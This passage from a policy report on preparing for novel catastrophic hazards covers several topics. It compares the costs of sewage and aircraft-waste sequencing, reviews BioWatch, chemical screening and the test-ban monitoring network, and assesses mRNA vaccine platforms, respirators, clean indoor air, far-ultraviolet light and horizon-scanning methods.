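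total reads = N × RA(1%) × C.

With C at 1%, the laboratory needs 100 ÷ (2.4 × 10⁻⁷), or about 420 million reads a week. (The published figure is 430 million. The difference comes from rounding the share above.) To raise the alarm at 0.01%, which is 100 people in a city of a million, it needs 100 times as many reads.

Grimm and colleagues estimate that weekly sampling at one site would cost $144,000 a year to raise an alarm when infections reach 1%, and $1.98 million to raise it at 0.01%. Lowering the threshold 100-fold raises the cost only about 14-fold because big sequencing machines are cheaper per read. If infections double every three days, the extra $1.8 million a year buys about 20 more days of warning, the time infections take to grow from 0.01% to 1%.

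The cost varies enormously from one set of samples to another.

| Source of the sewage | Reads a week for an alarm at 1% | Yearly cost, alarm at 1% | Yearly cost, alarm at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California | 430 million | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Southern California | 1.7 billion | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Ohio | 260 billion | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |

Differences between sewers and between laboratory methods probably explain much of the gap, so a government can't assume it will get the Californian price until it has tested its own sewage. The cost also depends on the type of virus. Detecting norovirus, which spreads through faeces, at 1% would cost at most $141,000 a year in any of the three places. Influenza was so rare in the data that some of the studies found none.

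Laboratories can cut the cost with capture probes, short strands of genetic material that stick to matching sequences and pull them out of the sample. With probes for respiratory viruses, the Northern Californian cost of an alarm at 0.01% fell from $1.98 million to $69,100. But probes work reliably only for the viruses they are designed to match. Norovirus was not one of them, and its share of reads fell fivefold in one study and rose 25-fold in the other. Relying on probes would save a government a lot of money but reduce some of its ability to detect an unexpected virus.

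These figures cover finding 100 reads from a virus, but a laboratory must also recognise them. If infections double every week, the reads arrive as roughly 3, 6, 13, 25 and 50 over the last five weeks. That growth is clear to someone already looking at that genetic sequence, but a laboratory would have to spot it among a vast number of others. Detecting an entirely new virus therefore probably costs more than these figures suggest.

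### Sampling aircraft instead of cities

Aircraft waste spends little time in pipes, so it contains fewer sewer bacteria than city sewage. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) compares waste from Boston's airport with sewage from a nearby treatment plant. Human viruses' share of the genetic material was typically 13 times as large in the airport samples, ranging from 5.5 to 120 times across ten groups of viruses. McLaren estimates that if one person in 1,000 had COVID-19, the sequencing needed to detect the virus would cost about $1,000 for a city sample and about $75 for an aircraft sample.

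The increase appeared in every group, so it would probably apply to a new virus too. But the analysis covered only four days in December 2023, at one airport. An aircraft sample also contains waste from far fewer people than a city sample, so it is more likely to miss an infection that is still rare. The other advantage of aircraft sampling is that travellers come from many countries, so sampling at one airport can reveal outbreaks abroad.

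Grimm's proposal would combine swabs from travellers with samples of aircraft waste. Swabbing at 20 American airports would cost $44 million and detect a respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it. Sampling aircraft waste at six airports would cost $10 million and detect a different set of pathogens before 0.04% of travellers had caught one. These thresholds come from simulations, and nobody has tested them with a system of this size.

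### Symptoms, wearable sensors or the environment

A health service could also sequence samples from people who are ill. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, a RAND study by Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026), compared three ways of deciding when and what to sequence.

- In the syndromic strategy, doctors report symptoms, and an unusual pattern prompts sequencing.
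- In the wearable strategy, devices that measure things like heart rate prompt it, perhaps before people feel ill.
- In the environmental strategy, laboratories sequence samples from the surroundings all the time, and do more of it when reports from elsewhere suggest an outbreak.

The researchers simulated a deployed military force facing the original COVID-19 virus, then varied the disease and the technology. In the main scenario, the environmental strategy improved detection most, followed by the wearable strategy. Their advantage over syndromic reporting shrank when the disease spread very easily, when few infections were asymptomatic, and when people became infectious soon after catching it. Under those conditions, many patients appear quickly, so sewage monitoring has less time to detect the outbreak first.

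Environmental sampling is most useful against a pathogen that spreads for weeks before anyone looks ill, because people would notice a fast and obviously lethal disease without it. The result may not hold in a city, where people are harder to monitor than soldiers. The researchers recommend a small real deployment because it is so uncertain how well sequencing would work in practice.

Simulations can easily understate the problem of false alarms from wearables. *Remote early detection of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a wearable-based algorithm* describes a trial in which devices gave earlier alerts than symptoms alone but also many more false ones. Some of the early alerts may have been luck, since an algorithm that raises frequent alarms is more likely to raise one by chance the day before someone falls ill.

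### American surveillance in 2026

The United States already has much of the equipment for metagenomic surveillance but mostly uses it to look for known diseases. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, June 2026), a Johns Hopkins assessment, found that most programmes use PCR to track familiar threats such as measles and influenza, and that only a few could detect an unexpected one.

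Funding is falling as well. From 2020 to 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance, which paid for about 1,500 sites covering 45% of the population. The budget fell to $155 million in 2026, and the President requested $70 million for 2027. Emergency funds paid for most of the surveillance from 2020 to 2026, and the remaining money will soon expire. By June the number of sites had fallen to about 1,300, according to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026).

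Untargeted sequencing has made some useful finds on a small scale. Lungfish (2026), a research group that works with CASPER, reports that weekly sequencing in Columbia, Missouri, unexpectedly detected H5N1 bird flu, hepatitis A and influenza C. But all three were already known to science. *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring*, a recent review, still lists detecting unrecognised pathogens as a prospective use.

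CASPER was sampling twenty cities by October 2025, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, and had shared 1.3 trillion reads by March 2026. Reliably detecting a silent pathogen might take far more sequencing. In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) recommend 145 billion reads a day from ten international airports, plus swabs from 10,000 volunteers. In nine days, the airports alone would produce as many reads as CASPER had shared.

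### BioWatch's false alarms

The American government has also spent more than twenty years looking for a short list of germs in the air. Its BioWatch program began in 2003, two years after letters containing anthrax killed five people. The program has air collectors in 30 cities, some of them in subways and airports, and laboratories test the samples for known biological weapons.

BioWatch, the U.S. programme for detecting bioterrorism, had produced dozens of false alarms by 2015, according to MPR News' *U.S. bioterrorism detection program is unreliable, report finds* (2015). Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) reported that the $1 billion system could not reliably distinguish harmless germs from lethal ones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the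 Department of Homeland Security did not know what BioWatch could detect. GAO's *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015) advised against any upgrade until the department knew.

The department then tried to develop a replacement that would monitor the air continuously for anything unusual, but it also had false alarms. GAO's *DHS Exploring New Methods to Replace BioWatch* warned that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce sensor readings similar to those from a biological weapon. The department hoped to train software to ignore them, but nobody had used such software to detect germs in a civilian city.

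The replacement did not arrive in time for the 2026 football World Cup. Before the tournament, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former officials and other experts, again called for an end to BioWatch in its present form. HSToday's *DHS BioWatch Can and Should Be Replaced Within Months, Report Urges* describes the commission's complaint that results can take up to 36 hours, by which time arriving patients would probably have alerted hospitals.

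BioWatch's record doesn't prove that a broader search would do better. Sequencing can distinguish a lethal germ from a harmless relative more reliably than a test for a few short stretches of DNA can, but only if it produces enough reads from the germ. BioWatch's main faults were that it was slow and often wrong, but it was a reasonable attempt at a problem that sewage sequencing doesn't address. People who breathe in anthrax spores do not infect each other, so an attack would not produce the sustained growth that sewage analysts look for. Some victims would fall ill within days, and antibiotics work best before symptoms appear, so weekly samples would probably come too late for many of them.

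### Looking for unknown chemicals

Chemists can search for unlisted poisons in a similar way. They pass a water sample through a column that separates the substances in it, then weigh the molecules precisely with a mass spectrometer. The machine also breaks molecules apart, and the weights of the pieces help identify the original molecules. A monitoring station on the Rhine near Basel has used this method to find industrial spills that tests for listed chemicals had missed.

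A single river sample can contain thousands of chemical signals, most of which chemists can't identify. Analysts look for sudden changes from the previous days, because a poison, unlike a virus, doesn't reproduce, so they can't wait to see whether it grows. These changes may come from a factory, a farm or heavy rain.

Another approach is to watch for harm instead of identifying the substance. Warsaw's waterworks attaches sensors to live mussels, which close their shells when the water is polluted. If enough of them close at once, the system raises the alarm, even if the pollutant was previously unknown. The system would miss a poison that affects people but not mussels.

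Air is harder to protect because a nerve agent can kill within minutes. Portable detectors mostly compare what they find with a list of known agents. By the time a laboratory identified a new agent, the victims' symptoms would already have made the attack obvious. A quick alarm could still save lives if it automatically stopped trains and changed the ventilation.

### A network built to catch nuclear tests

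The monitoring network built for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is the best example of surveillance that later proved useful for other hazards. The treaty has not entered into force, but its organisation in Vienna already runs most of the planned 337 stations and laboratories. Seismometers record ground shaking, underwater microphones and low-frequency sound sensors pick up the sound of explosions, and air samplers collect radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

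It also recorded the earthquake that caused the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which killed about 230,000 people. The organisation had no arrangement at the time for sending its data to tsunami warning centres. Member states began to allow this in 2005, and warning centres in several countries now receive the data within minutes.

After the earthquake in Japan in March 2011, the network sent seismic data to tsunami centres. Its air samplers then tracked radioactivity from the damaged Fukushima power plant, which they could detect across the northern hemisphere within about two weeks. In 2017 its underwater microphones picked up a sound that helped searchers looking for a missing Argentine submarine.

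The network could do these jobs because it continuously records physical signals that many events produce. It had the equipment to help with tsunamis before 2004 but lacked permission and a connection to the people who needed the data. A government building a surveillance network could arrange both in advance, with rules that let it share data on hazards the network wasn't meant for. But the test ban network was reused only for events that shake the ground, make a loud noise or release radioactivity, and it would not detect a virus.

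### What an early alarm is worth

In *The Value of Environmental Surveillance for Pandemic Response* (2024), Nascimento de Lima, Lim and colleagues modelled a new pandemic similar to COVID-19. In their model, environmental surveillance cut first-year deaths by about 11%, from 149 to 132 per 100,000 people, for a net benefit of $1,620 per person. In a country the size of the United States, this reduction would save nearly 60,000 lives.

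Earlier detection helps only if someone acts sooner because of it. If infections double every three days, a response that starts two weeks earlier faces about one twenty-fifth as many cases. But if officials wait for patients to appear in hospital before acting, the early alarm makes no difference. GAO made the same point about BioWatch, noting that the number of lives saved by faster detection would depend on a response that the department running the program did not control.

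COVID-19 showed how long governments can wait to act after a warning. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January, but Britain did not order people to stay at home until 23 March. Governments might have found it even easier to delay their response to an earlier signal from sewage, before there were any patients.

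Laboratories also need better connections to officials. Adalja and colleagues found that some American programmes have no link to the local health officials who would have to act, and that data from airport screening doesn't always reach the nearest city. They recommend explicit targets for how long results and decisions should take. If infections double every three days, a one-week delay means five times as many infections.

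A government could decide in advance how to respond to each level of evidence. One suspicious sample might lead to a repeat test and more sampling nearby. Growth at several sites might justify testing people directly, warning hospitals and starting work on a vaccine. The early steps are cheap, so officials can take them even when an alarm is probably false.

### Which of the six hazards surveillance would catch

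Metagenomic sequencing helps most against engineered pathogens, especially those that spread before causing symptoms. It would probably miss mirror bacteria, because the usual methods can't copy their DNA. Ordinary mass spectrometry wouldn't distinguish them from ordinary bacteria either, since a molecule and its mirror image weigh the same. Scientists have made a mirror-image version of a DNA-copying enzyme, so a test for mirror bacteria may be possible, but someone would have to develop it beforehand.

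Untargeted chemical screening could find a new agent in a water supply, but it would usually be too slow for one in the air. None of this equipment would detect a cyber-attack, which requires software that monitors computer networks. Detecting small drones also requires separate sensors. Ukraine tracks larger attack drones with thousands of microphones that pick up the sound of their engines.

Doctors' reports of clusters of unexplained illness came last in RAND's comparison, but they may be the broadest system for detecting a hazard nobody has listed. They can give warning of a new virus, a mirror bacterium, a poison or a radiation leak even when the doctors don't know the cause. The warning will often come later than one from a sewage sample, and the reports will miss anything that doesn't make people ill. But reporting costs little and is useful every winter, so it is closer to a no-regret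 preparation than sequencing, which covers many hazards but only biological ones.

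## Vaccine platforms, protective equipment and clean indoor air

Developing a vaccine after surveillance finds a new virus has usually taken years. A countermeasure platform can cut that time by reusing the same method to make vaccines, drugs or tests for different threats, with only one component changed each time. Respirators and air filters need no changes, so people can use them before anyone has identified the virus.

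### What changes in an mRNA vaccine

Cells make proteins by following instructions carried by messenger RNA, or mRNA. An mRNA vaccine delivers the instructions for one of the pathogen's proteins. The recipient's cells make that protein for a short time, and the immune system learns to recognise it.

To aim the vaccine at a different virus, scientists rewrite the part of the mRNA that encodes the protein. The rest can stay the same, including the ends of the molecule that keep it stable, the tiny fat droplets that carry it into cells, and the enzymes and machines that make it. Manufacturers can switch vaccines without learning to grow a new virus, which makers of many older vaccines have to do.

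The platform doesn't guarantee that a new vaccine will work. Moderna and CureVac both made mRNA vaccines that target the same COVID-19 protein. Moderna's was 94% effective in its main trial and CureVac's was 48% effective, probably because CureVac's used a lower dose and a different form of RNA, and was tested against newer variants. Scientists also need a protein that makes a good target. They have known HIV's outer protein for decades and still have no vaccine, partly because that protein varies so much.

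### Where the 100 days would go

In 2021 CEPI, an international fund for vaccines against epidemic diseases, proposed having a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. The G7 and G20 governments backed this 100 Days Mission, which now covers tests and treatments too. American regulators first authorised Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine 342 days after the virus's genome was published on 11 January 2020.

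| Stage | Time Moderna took | What a platform does |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 days | Shortens it greatly, if scientists know the right protein |
| First batch and safety checks | 63 days | Shortens it |
| Human trials | 245 days to the first efficacy result | Shortens them little by itself |
| Emergency approval | 32 days | Lets regulators reuse earlier data |
| Manufacture | Fewer than 20 million doses by the end of 2020 | Speeds up the switch to a new product, but not the supply of materials |

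The design took two days because researchers had already spent years on related coronaviruses. While studying MERS, they had found two small changes that hold the spike protein in the shape antibodies need to recognise, and the same changes worked for COVID-19.

The trials took longest because researchers had to wait for volunteers to fall ill. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people and gave half of them a placebo. Illnesses counted only from 14 days after the second dose, which was 42 days after the first. The first efficacy result was based on 95 cases.

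Researchers could save most of this time by measuring antibodies instead of waiting for participants to fall ill. That works if they already know what level of antibodies protects people against a close relative of the virus. They could also start with safety data from a nearly identical vaccine. Neither shortcut is available for an entirely new kind of pathogen. Shorter trials would also leave more to learn after approval, although even Moderna's trial was too small to detect the rare heart inflammation later found in some recipients.

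Regulators can examine the fixed parts of a platform in advance and then focus on what is new, as they do when companies update COVID-19 vaccines. Emergency powers can shorten the review further. Manufacturing is harder to speed up because producers need enough fat droplets, vials and cold storage for billions of doses. Pfizer cut its 2020 production target from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because its supply chain took longer than expected to build.

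A government can pay in advance for spare vaccine capacity that it may need later. Under a ten-year agreement with Britain, Moderna built a plant near Oxford that makes seasonal vaccines in ordinary years and could produce up to 250 million doses a year in a pandemic. The seasonal work keeps the plant's staff in practice.

### What an earlier COVID-19 vaccine might have saved

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated that meeting the 100-day target would have prevented 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021. That is 57% of the excess deaths in the countries they modelled, which excluded China.

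In the main scenario, vaccination starts on 20 April 2020, 232 days earlier than it did, and then proceeds at the pace of the real campaign. Governments keep their restrictions for as long as they did in reality, and the vaccine saves 8.33 million lives. If they instead lift restrictions once enough people are vaccinated, it saves 5.76 million lives, and the average country spends 70 fewer days under restrictions. With the original restrictions, but with no supply shortages and better health systems, it saves 11.01 million.

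The assumption about pace is generous, because companies used much of 2020 to build up production during the trials and would have had to supply the same number of doses after only 100 days. Barnsley and colleagues add that earlier vaccination could have changed how the virus evolved, for better or worse. CEPI helped fund the study, although the researchers say they had full freedom in designing it. Even a small fraction of the estimated benefit would save many lives.

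The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report*, published in January 2026, judged the mission "not yet achievable in many areas". Funding for research on tests, treatments and vaccines fell again in the 2024 financial year, and treatments lost the most. In 2025 the United States closed both Project NextGen, which was developing better COVID-19 vaccines, and a network of centres looking for antiviral drugs. The systems for starting a rapid response are still largely untested.

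Most candidate products have stopped at Phase 1, the first small trials in people, according to the secretariat's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026). Funding for platforms held up better, but most of it came from the US government.

### Prototype pathogens and broad-spectrum drugs

The MERS research suggests a way to prepare for viruses nobody has seen. Scientists choose one or two prototype pathogens to represent each viral family, then work out which protein to target, how to stabilise it and what immune response protects people. If a relative appears, they adapt that work instead of starting again. The task is large but finite, since there are about 25 viral families according to CEPI's *100 Days Mission*.

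Knowledge about one virus is less useful for making a vaccine against a less similar one. A yellow fever vaccine has existed since the 1930s, but there is still none for hepatitis C, a virus that biologists long placed in the same family. Someone engineering a virus could also change the protein that the prototype vaccine targets. A team that understood the original might adapt quickly to a small change, but most of its earlier work would not help against an entirely new protein.

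Broad-spectrum antivirals are drugs that work against several viruses. Many RNA viruses copy their genes with similar enzymes, and remdesivir, for example, works by imitating a building block of RNA and jamming the enzyme that uses it. Its results have varied widely:

- Among COVID-19 patients at high risk who received it early, 0.7% went to hospital or died, compared with 5.3% on a placebo.
- In a World Health Organization trial of patients already in hospital, 14.5% died with remdesivir and 15.6% without it.
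- In a trial during the Ebola outbreak in Congo, 53% of patients given remdesivir died, compared with about 34% of those given either of two antibody treatments designed for Ebola.

A broad drug can therefore be much worse than a specific one, and it may need to reach patients within days of first symptoms. Other researchers are trying to block human proteins that many viruses depend on. This could work across virus families, but healthy cells often need the same proteins, so side effects are more likely. Neither approach treats bacterial infections.

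Developers also have little commercial reason to keep working on a treatment once an outbreak ends. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports that several candidates, including remdesivir and favipiravir, dropped out of development as outbreaks faded or companies changed strategy. A new Therapeutics Development Coalition could begin with two viral families, but its initial funding is limited.

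### The American retreat from mRNA

On 5 August 2025 the US health department, led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It said the vaccines did not protect effectively against upper respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza, and Kennedy argued that they could encourage viruses to mutate. The department wanted to move the money to other platforms, including vaccines made from whole killed viruses. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, soon gave another reason, that mRNA vaccines had lost the public's trust.

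Many vaccine scientists objected. Protection against COVID-19 infection did fade within months, but protection against severe illness lasted longer, and saving lives is the main purpose of a pandemic vaccine. Viruses mutate as they copy themselves in infected people, and several major COVID-19 variants emerged before most people could get a vaccine. Moderna had reported in June 2025 that its mRNA influenza vaccine led to 26.6% fewer influenza cases than a standard vaccine in a trial of about 40,800 adults aged 50 or over.

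The argument about trust is harder to answer, because a vaccine doesn't protect people who refuse it. Distrust may justify paying for a second platform as well. It is a weaker reason to give up the faster one, because whole-virus vaccines require growing the virus in bulk, which would be slow and risky with an engineered pathogen.

Other funders have replaced only part of the American money. The United States also cancelled a contract for Moderna's bird flu vaccine in May 2025, and in December CEPI promised up to $54.3 million for the vaccine's final trial. The secretariat found that platform funding was resilient, but it used 2024 figures, from before these cuts.

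### Protection before anyone identifies the pathogen

A vaccine that arrived in 100 days could still come too late. If infections doubled every three days and nothing slowed them, 100 days would allow 33 doublings, enough for one case to become more than eight billion. Real epidemics slow well before that, but people need some protection until a vaccine arrives.

For diseases that spread through the air, engineers often estimate the chance of infection in a shared room with the Wells–Riley model:

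P = 1 − e^(−d), where d = (I × q × b × t) ÷ Q.

Here, I is the number of infectious people in the room, and q is the amount of infectious material each one breathes out per hour. A person breathes a volume b of air per hour and spends t hours in the room, and Q is the volume of clean air supplied per hour. The formula is the same whichever pathogen is present, although q varies greatly between diseases.

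Suppose someone has a 20% chance of infection in a stuffy office, which makes d about 0.22. Tripling the supply of clean air divides d by three and cuts the risk to about 7%. A respirator that removes 90% of the particles would alone cut the risk to about 2%, and using both would cut it to about 0.7%. The model assumes the room's air is evenly mixed, so it understates the risk to someone standing close to an infectious person.

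### Stockpiled respirators

A respirator seals against the face so that the wearer breathes through a mat of fine, usually electrically charged fibres. The fibres catch particles that hit them, drift into them or are attracted by the charge. An N95, the common disposable type, must stop at least 95% of particles of about the size that gets through most easily. Air that leaks around the edges isn't filtered, so fit can matter more than the filter material.

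Trials comparing N95s with medical masks among health workers have given mixed results. In an American trial that followed 2,862 health workers over several winters, influenza infected 8.2% of those assigned N95s each season and 7.2% of those assigned medical masks, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants wore the masks only near patients, so they could have caught influenza elsewhere. In a trial of 1,669 hospital workers in Beijing, 7.2% of those who wore N95s throughout their shifts developed a respiratory illness, compared with 17% of those who wore medical masks, but there was no clear difference in laboratory-confirmed viral infections.

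These trials compared respirators with masks, and they tested both the equipment and the effect of telling people to wear it. Workers would probably wear it more carefully in a pandemic that killed many of those infected.

Disposable N95s cost about a dollar each. A reusable rubber respirator costs perhaps $30 with filters and can last for years. At that price, buying one for each of 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, before storage and fitting. Respirators make breathing and talking harder, can hurt the skin, and do not seal over a beard. People with serious lung disease may be unable to wear them.

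Stockpiles also need upkeep. After 2006 California spent about $200 million on emergency medical supplies, including about 50 million N95s and three mobile hospitals. It cut the programme in 2011, saving about $5.8 million a year in maintenance, and was short of respirators when COVID-19 arrived.

In ordinary years, respirators filter wildfire smoke and can protect people caring for someone with influenza. Even medical masks may help against colds. In a Norwegian trial of 4,647 adults, 8.9% of those asked to wear a mask in public for two weeks reported respiratory symptoms, compared with 12.2% of the others. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected their answers.

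### Ventilation and filtration

Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, while a filter cleans the air already in the room. Engineers measure their combined effect in equivalent air changes per hour, the number of times each hour that a room receives its own volume of clean air. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends at least five where possible.

The largest field study compared COVID-19 cases in 10,441 classrooms in the Marche region of Italy, 316 of which had mechanical ventilation. Students in the ventilated classrooms had at least a 74% lower risk of infection. The study was not randomised, so newer buildings or different local outbreaks might explain some of the gap. A randomised trial in three Australian care homes put air filters in the rooms of 135 residents for part of the study. The odds of a respiratory infection were roughly 40% lower with the filters,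 but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

Portable filters cost a few hundred dollars, and people can build one from a fan and furnace filters for less than $100. Putting two $250 machines in each of a million classrooms would cost $500 million, plus electricity and replacement filters. The machines are safe, though people tend to switch off noisy ones. Some electronic air cleaners produce ozone, which irritates the lungs, and opening windows can let in smoke.

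Air filters can be used every day, unlike stockpiled equipment. Portable filters typically remove about half the fine particles in a home, including smoke, and may reduce colds and influenza. A school could therefore find them worth their cost even if no new pathogen appeared, which makes them a no-regret preparation in the more demanding sense used in climate policy.

### Far-ultraviolet light

For almost a century, hospitals have used ultraviolet lamps to kill airborne germs. The usual wavelength, 254 nanometres, can burn eyes and skin, so installers aim the lamps at the air near the ceiling. Far-ultraviolet lamps produce light at about 222 nanometres. Proteins absorb this light so strongly that most of it stops in the dead outer layer of skin or at the surface of the eye. Viruses and bacteria are so small that the light can still reach their genes and proteins.

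In a room-sized chamber, five far-ultraviolet lamps reduced airborne bacteria by 98%, equivalent to 184 extra air changes an hour. In a working room where staff cleaned mouse cages, far-ultraviolet light cut an airborne mouse virus by 99.8%.

Evidence that ultraviolet light prevents illness is weaker, and most of it comes from the older lamps. In Philadelphia-area schools during a measles epidemic in 1941, 13% of vulnerable children caught the disease in classrooms with lamps, compared with 54% in classrooms without them. Later trials in other schools found much less benefit, perhaps because the children also met on buses and at home. In a recent trial in four South Australian care homes, residents had 9% fewer respiratory infections when the lamps were on, a difference that could have been due to chance.

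A far-ultraviolet fixture usually costs between several hundred and a few thousand dollars. Short studies have found little harm to skin or eyes, and in 2022 an American occupational health body raised its recommended exposure limit for eyes about sevenfold. Nobody has yet followed large numbers of people who spent decades under the lamps. The light also produces ozone, which can react with household chemicals to form fine particles. Ventilation removes both, but the rooms where the lamps would help most are often poorly ventilated.

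The lamps could reduce colds and influenza in ordinary years, but they do not remove smoke. A government could pay for larger trials in care homes now, and install the lamps widely only if the trials showed that they prevented illness.

### The OpenAI Foundation's preference

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, has money to pay for such trials. In March 2026, it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year across all its programmes, including one on making society resilient to AI's risks (Taylor, 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*).

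By early June Zaremba, the head of that programme, had written in *Resilience in the age of AI* that its work in biology would give priority to pathogen-agnostic measures, because AI could help people create many different biological threats. The essay names protective equipment, indoor air cleaning, medical countermeasures and better detection. The Foundation was then finalising more than $130 million in grants, but these also covered cyber-security, AI safety and young people.

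A $17.2 million grant announced since then went to detection. SecureBio, which sequences sewage and nasal swabs, received it to cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three. On 1 October, the OpenAI Foundation still linked to Zaremba's essay as the programme's latest news, so it is unclear how much the foundation will spend on respirators or clean air.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will begin with early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments, according to the government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The government is providing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million between them. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the companies' share is credits and access to models, not cash. The credits can therefore help a laboratory design a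 vaccine but can't pay for respirators.

### Protection beyond biology

All these measures could help against engineered pathogens, but clean air does little against one that spreads through food, water or touch. The physical measures have a clear advantage against mirror bacteria. Filters trap particles by size, and ultraviolet light damages mirror-image DNA too, but an mRNA vaccine cannot make the body produce mirror-image proteins. Mirror bacteria could still infect people through food or a wound.

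Of these measures, reusable respirators cover the widest range of hazards because many can take a cartridge that absorbs gases. With a cartridge fitted, they could protect against some new chemical agents, though it may not absorb an unfamiliar gas and some nerve agents also enter through the skin. Particle filters would help against an unlisted hazard, such as radioactive fallout, if it spread as dust, smoke or droplets.

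These measures protect against a range of hazards, mainly biological ones, and would not stop a cyber-attack or an armed drone. A cyber-attack that cut the power would also switch off air cleaners and ultraviolet lamps, but most respirators would keep working.

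## Horizon scanning and technology assessment in government

A government can stock the right respirator cartridges for an unfamiliar gas only if someone warns it about the gas and works out what the cartridges must absorb. The first task is horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. The second is technology assessment, expert study of a technology's likely effects and the policy choices it raises.

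With mirror bacteria, for example, someone scanning might notice that chemists can make larger mirror-image proteins than they could a few years ago. Assessors would ask how close chemists are to making a living mirror-image cell, what such a cell would do to people and crops, and whether the law should ban building one. A scan can cover dozens of subjects in a one-day meeting, while an assessment of one subject can take a team more than a year.

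People often confuse horizon scanning with listing the next few threats expected to arrive. *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of invasive species research, criticizes many studies called horizon scans for only predicting which foreign species will arrive soon. A real scan would look for changes, such as a new shipping route, that could bring in species nobody is watching.

### A scan of bioengineering, step by step

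In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues looked for new, plausible and important developments in biology. They used a version of the Delphi technique, in which experts give their opinions privately, learn what others think, and then answer again.

First, 38 participants from 13 countries suggested two to five issues each. The organisers asked for specific developments, such as a particular upcoming change to the rules on modified crops, rather than broad topics. After merging duplicates, they had 83 issues.

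Each participant then privately gave every issue a score from 0 to 1,000 and noted whether they had heard of it before. Some people score more generously than others, so the organisers converted each score into a z-score:

z = (score − participant's average score) ÷ standard deviation of that participant's scores.

Suppose one participant's scores average 700 with a standard deviation of 100, and another's average 400 with a standard deviation of 150. An 800 from the first and a 550 from the second both become +1, so they count equally.

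The 41 issues with the highest average z-scores went forward. At least two participants acted as "cynics" for each issue and read up on it. In October 2019, 25 of the 38 participants met in Cambridge, discussed each issue for about ten minutes and scored it again in private. The person who had proposed an issue could not speak until three others had. The top 20 issues made the final list.

Eleven of those 20 had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round, including four of the final top five. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion changed people's minds. But picking 20 of the 41 issues at random would bring in about ten from outside the first top 20 on average (20 × 21/41 ≈ 10.2). By this measure, the second ranking was almost unrelated to the first. Either the participants learned a great deal in ten minutes per issue, or much of the scoring was noise. Thirteen people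 had also dropped out between the rounds. Having a second group score the same 41 issues would show how much the list depends on who scores it.

The organisers also worried that experts would discard unlikely but serious possibilities. They secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative issues, and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Four of the nine speculative proposals reached the final list, compared with about one in five of the rest. Nine proposals is a small sample, but other organisers could easily copy the method.

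Several issues on the list are relevant to the six hazards. One was the lack of biosecurity guidelines for cloud laboratories. Another, expected to matter within five years, was that better protein design could produce agents more lethal than existing ones. The AI-redesigned proteins that got past DNA screening came five years after the scan.

### How often scans have been right

An earlier scan, which some of the same people ran in 2017, was better at identifying important subjects than at predicting their timing. It listed human genome editing as likely to matter within five years, and a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited twins the following year. It also listed platform technologies for fighting pandemics but put them more than ten years away, though vaccine makers were using them against COVID-19 three years later. A government trying to work out which hazard will come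 first needs the timing most.

The longest record comes from annual scans of threats to wildlife, which William Sutherland of Cambridge University has led since 2009. Kemp and colleagues credit these scans with identifying microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before the public noticed them. Each new scan also reviews the one from ten years earlier.

In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues revisited six of the fifteen issues from 2016. They count one of these, artificial superintelligence, as having developed rapidly. However, the software they describe identifies species and sorts recordings, which is useful but far short of superintelligence.

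Another issue in the scan was unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the ice melts. It has not happened, because an international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans it for at least 16 years. A warning that leads people to prevent the danger will look like a false alarm ten years later. But this scan can't be credited with the ban, since five Arctic states had promised in July 2015, months before the scan was published, to keep their boats from fishing there without rules.

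The edition before that, Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues' *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025*, reported that electric cars had far exceeded the projection in the 2015 scan. That scan projected that 2% of the world's passenger cars might be electric by 2020. About 5% of cars sold in 2020 were electric, but only about 1% of cars on the road were electric at the end of that year, so if the projection meant cars in use, it was too high.

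These reviews also cover only selected issues. The 2025 edition describes its review as a summary of issues that the scan had correctly identified as growing in impact, so it can't give a success rate. Kemp and colleagues cite one study that gives a success rate, for a Delphi exercise on health care that was right about 14 of 18 developments. That figure means little without knowing how many of the 18 an ordinary doctor would have predicted.

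A fair test of horizon scanning would need two measures. The first compares the share of listed issues that later became important with the share of rejected issues that did. Kemp and colleagues published the scores for all their issues, so someone could make this comparison in 2030. The second is the share of important developments that were on the list. This second measure matters most for a hazard nobody has listed, and none of these reviews reports it.

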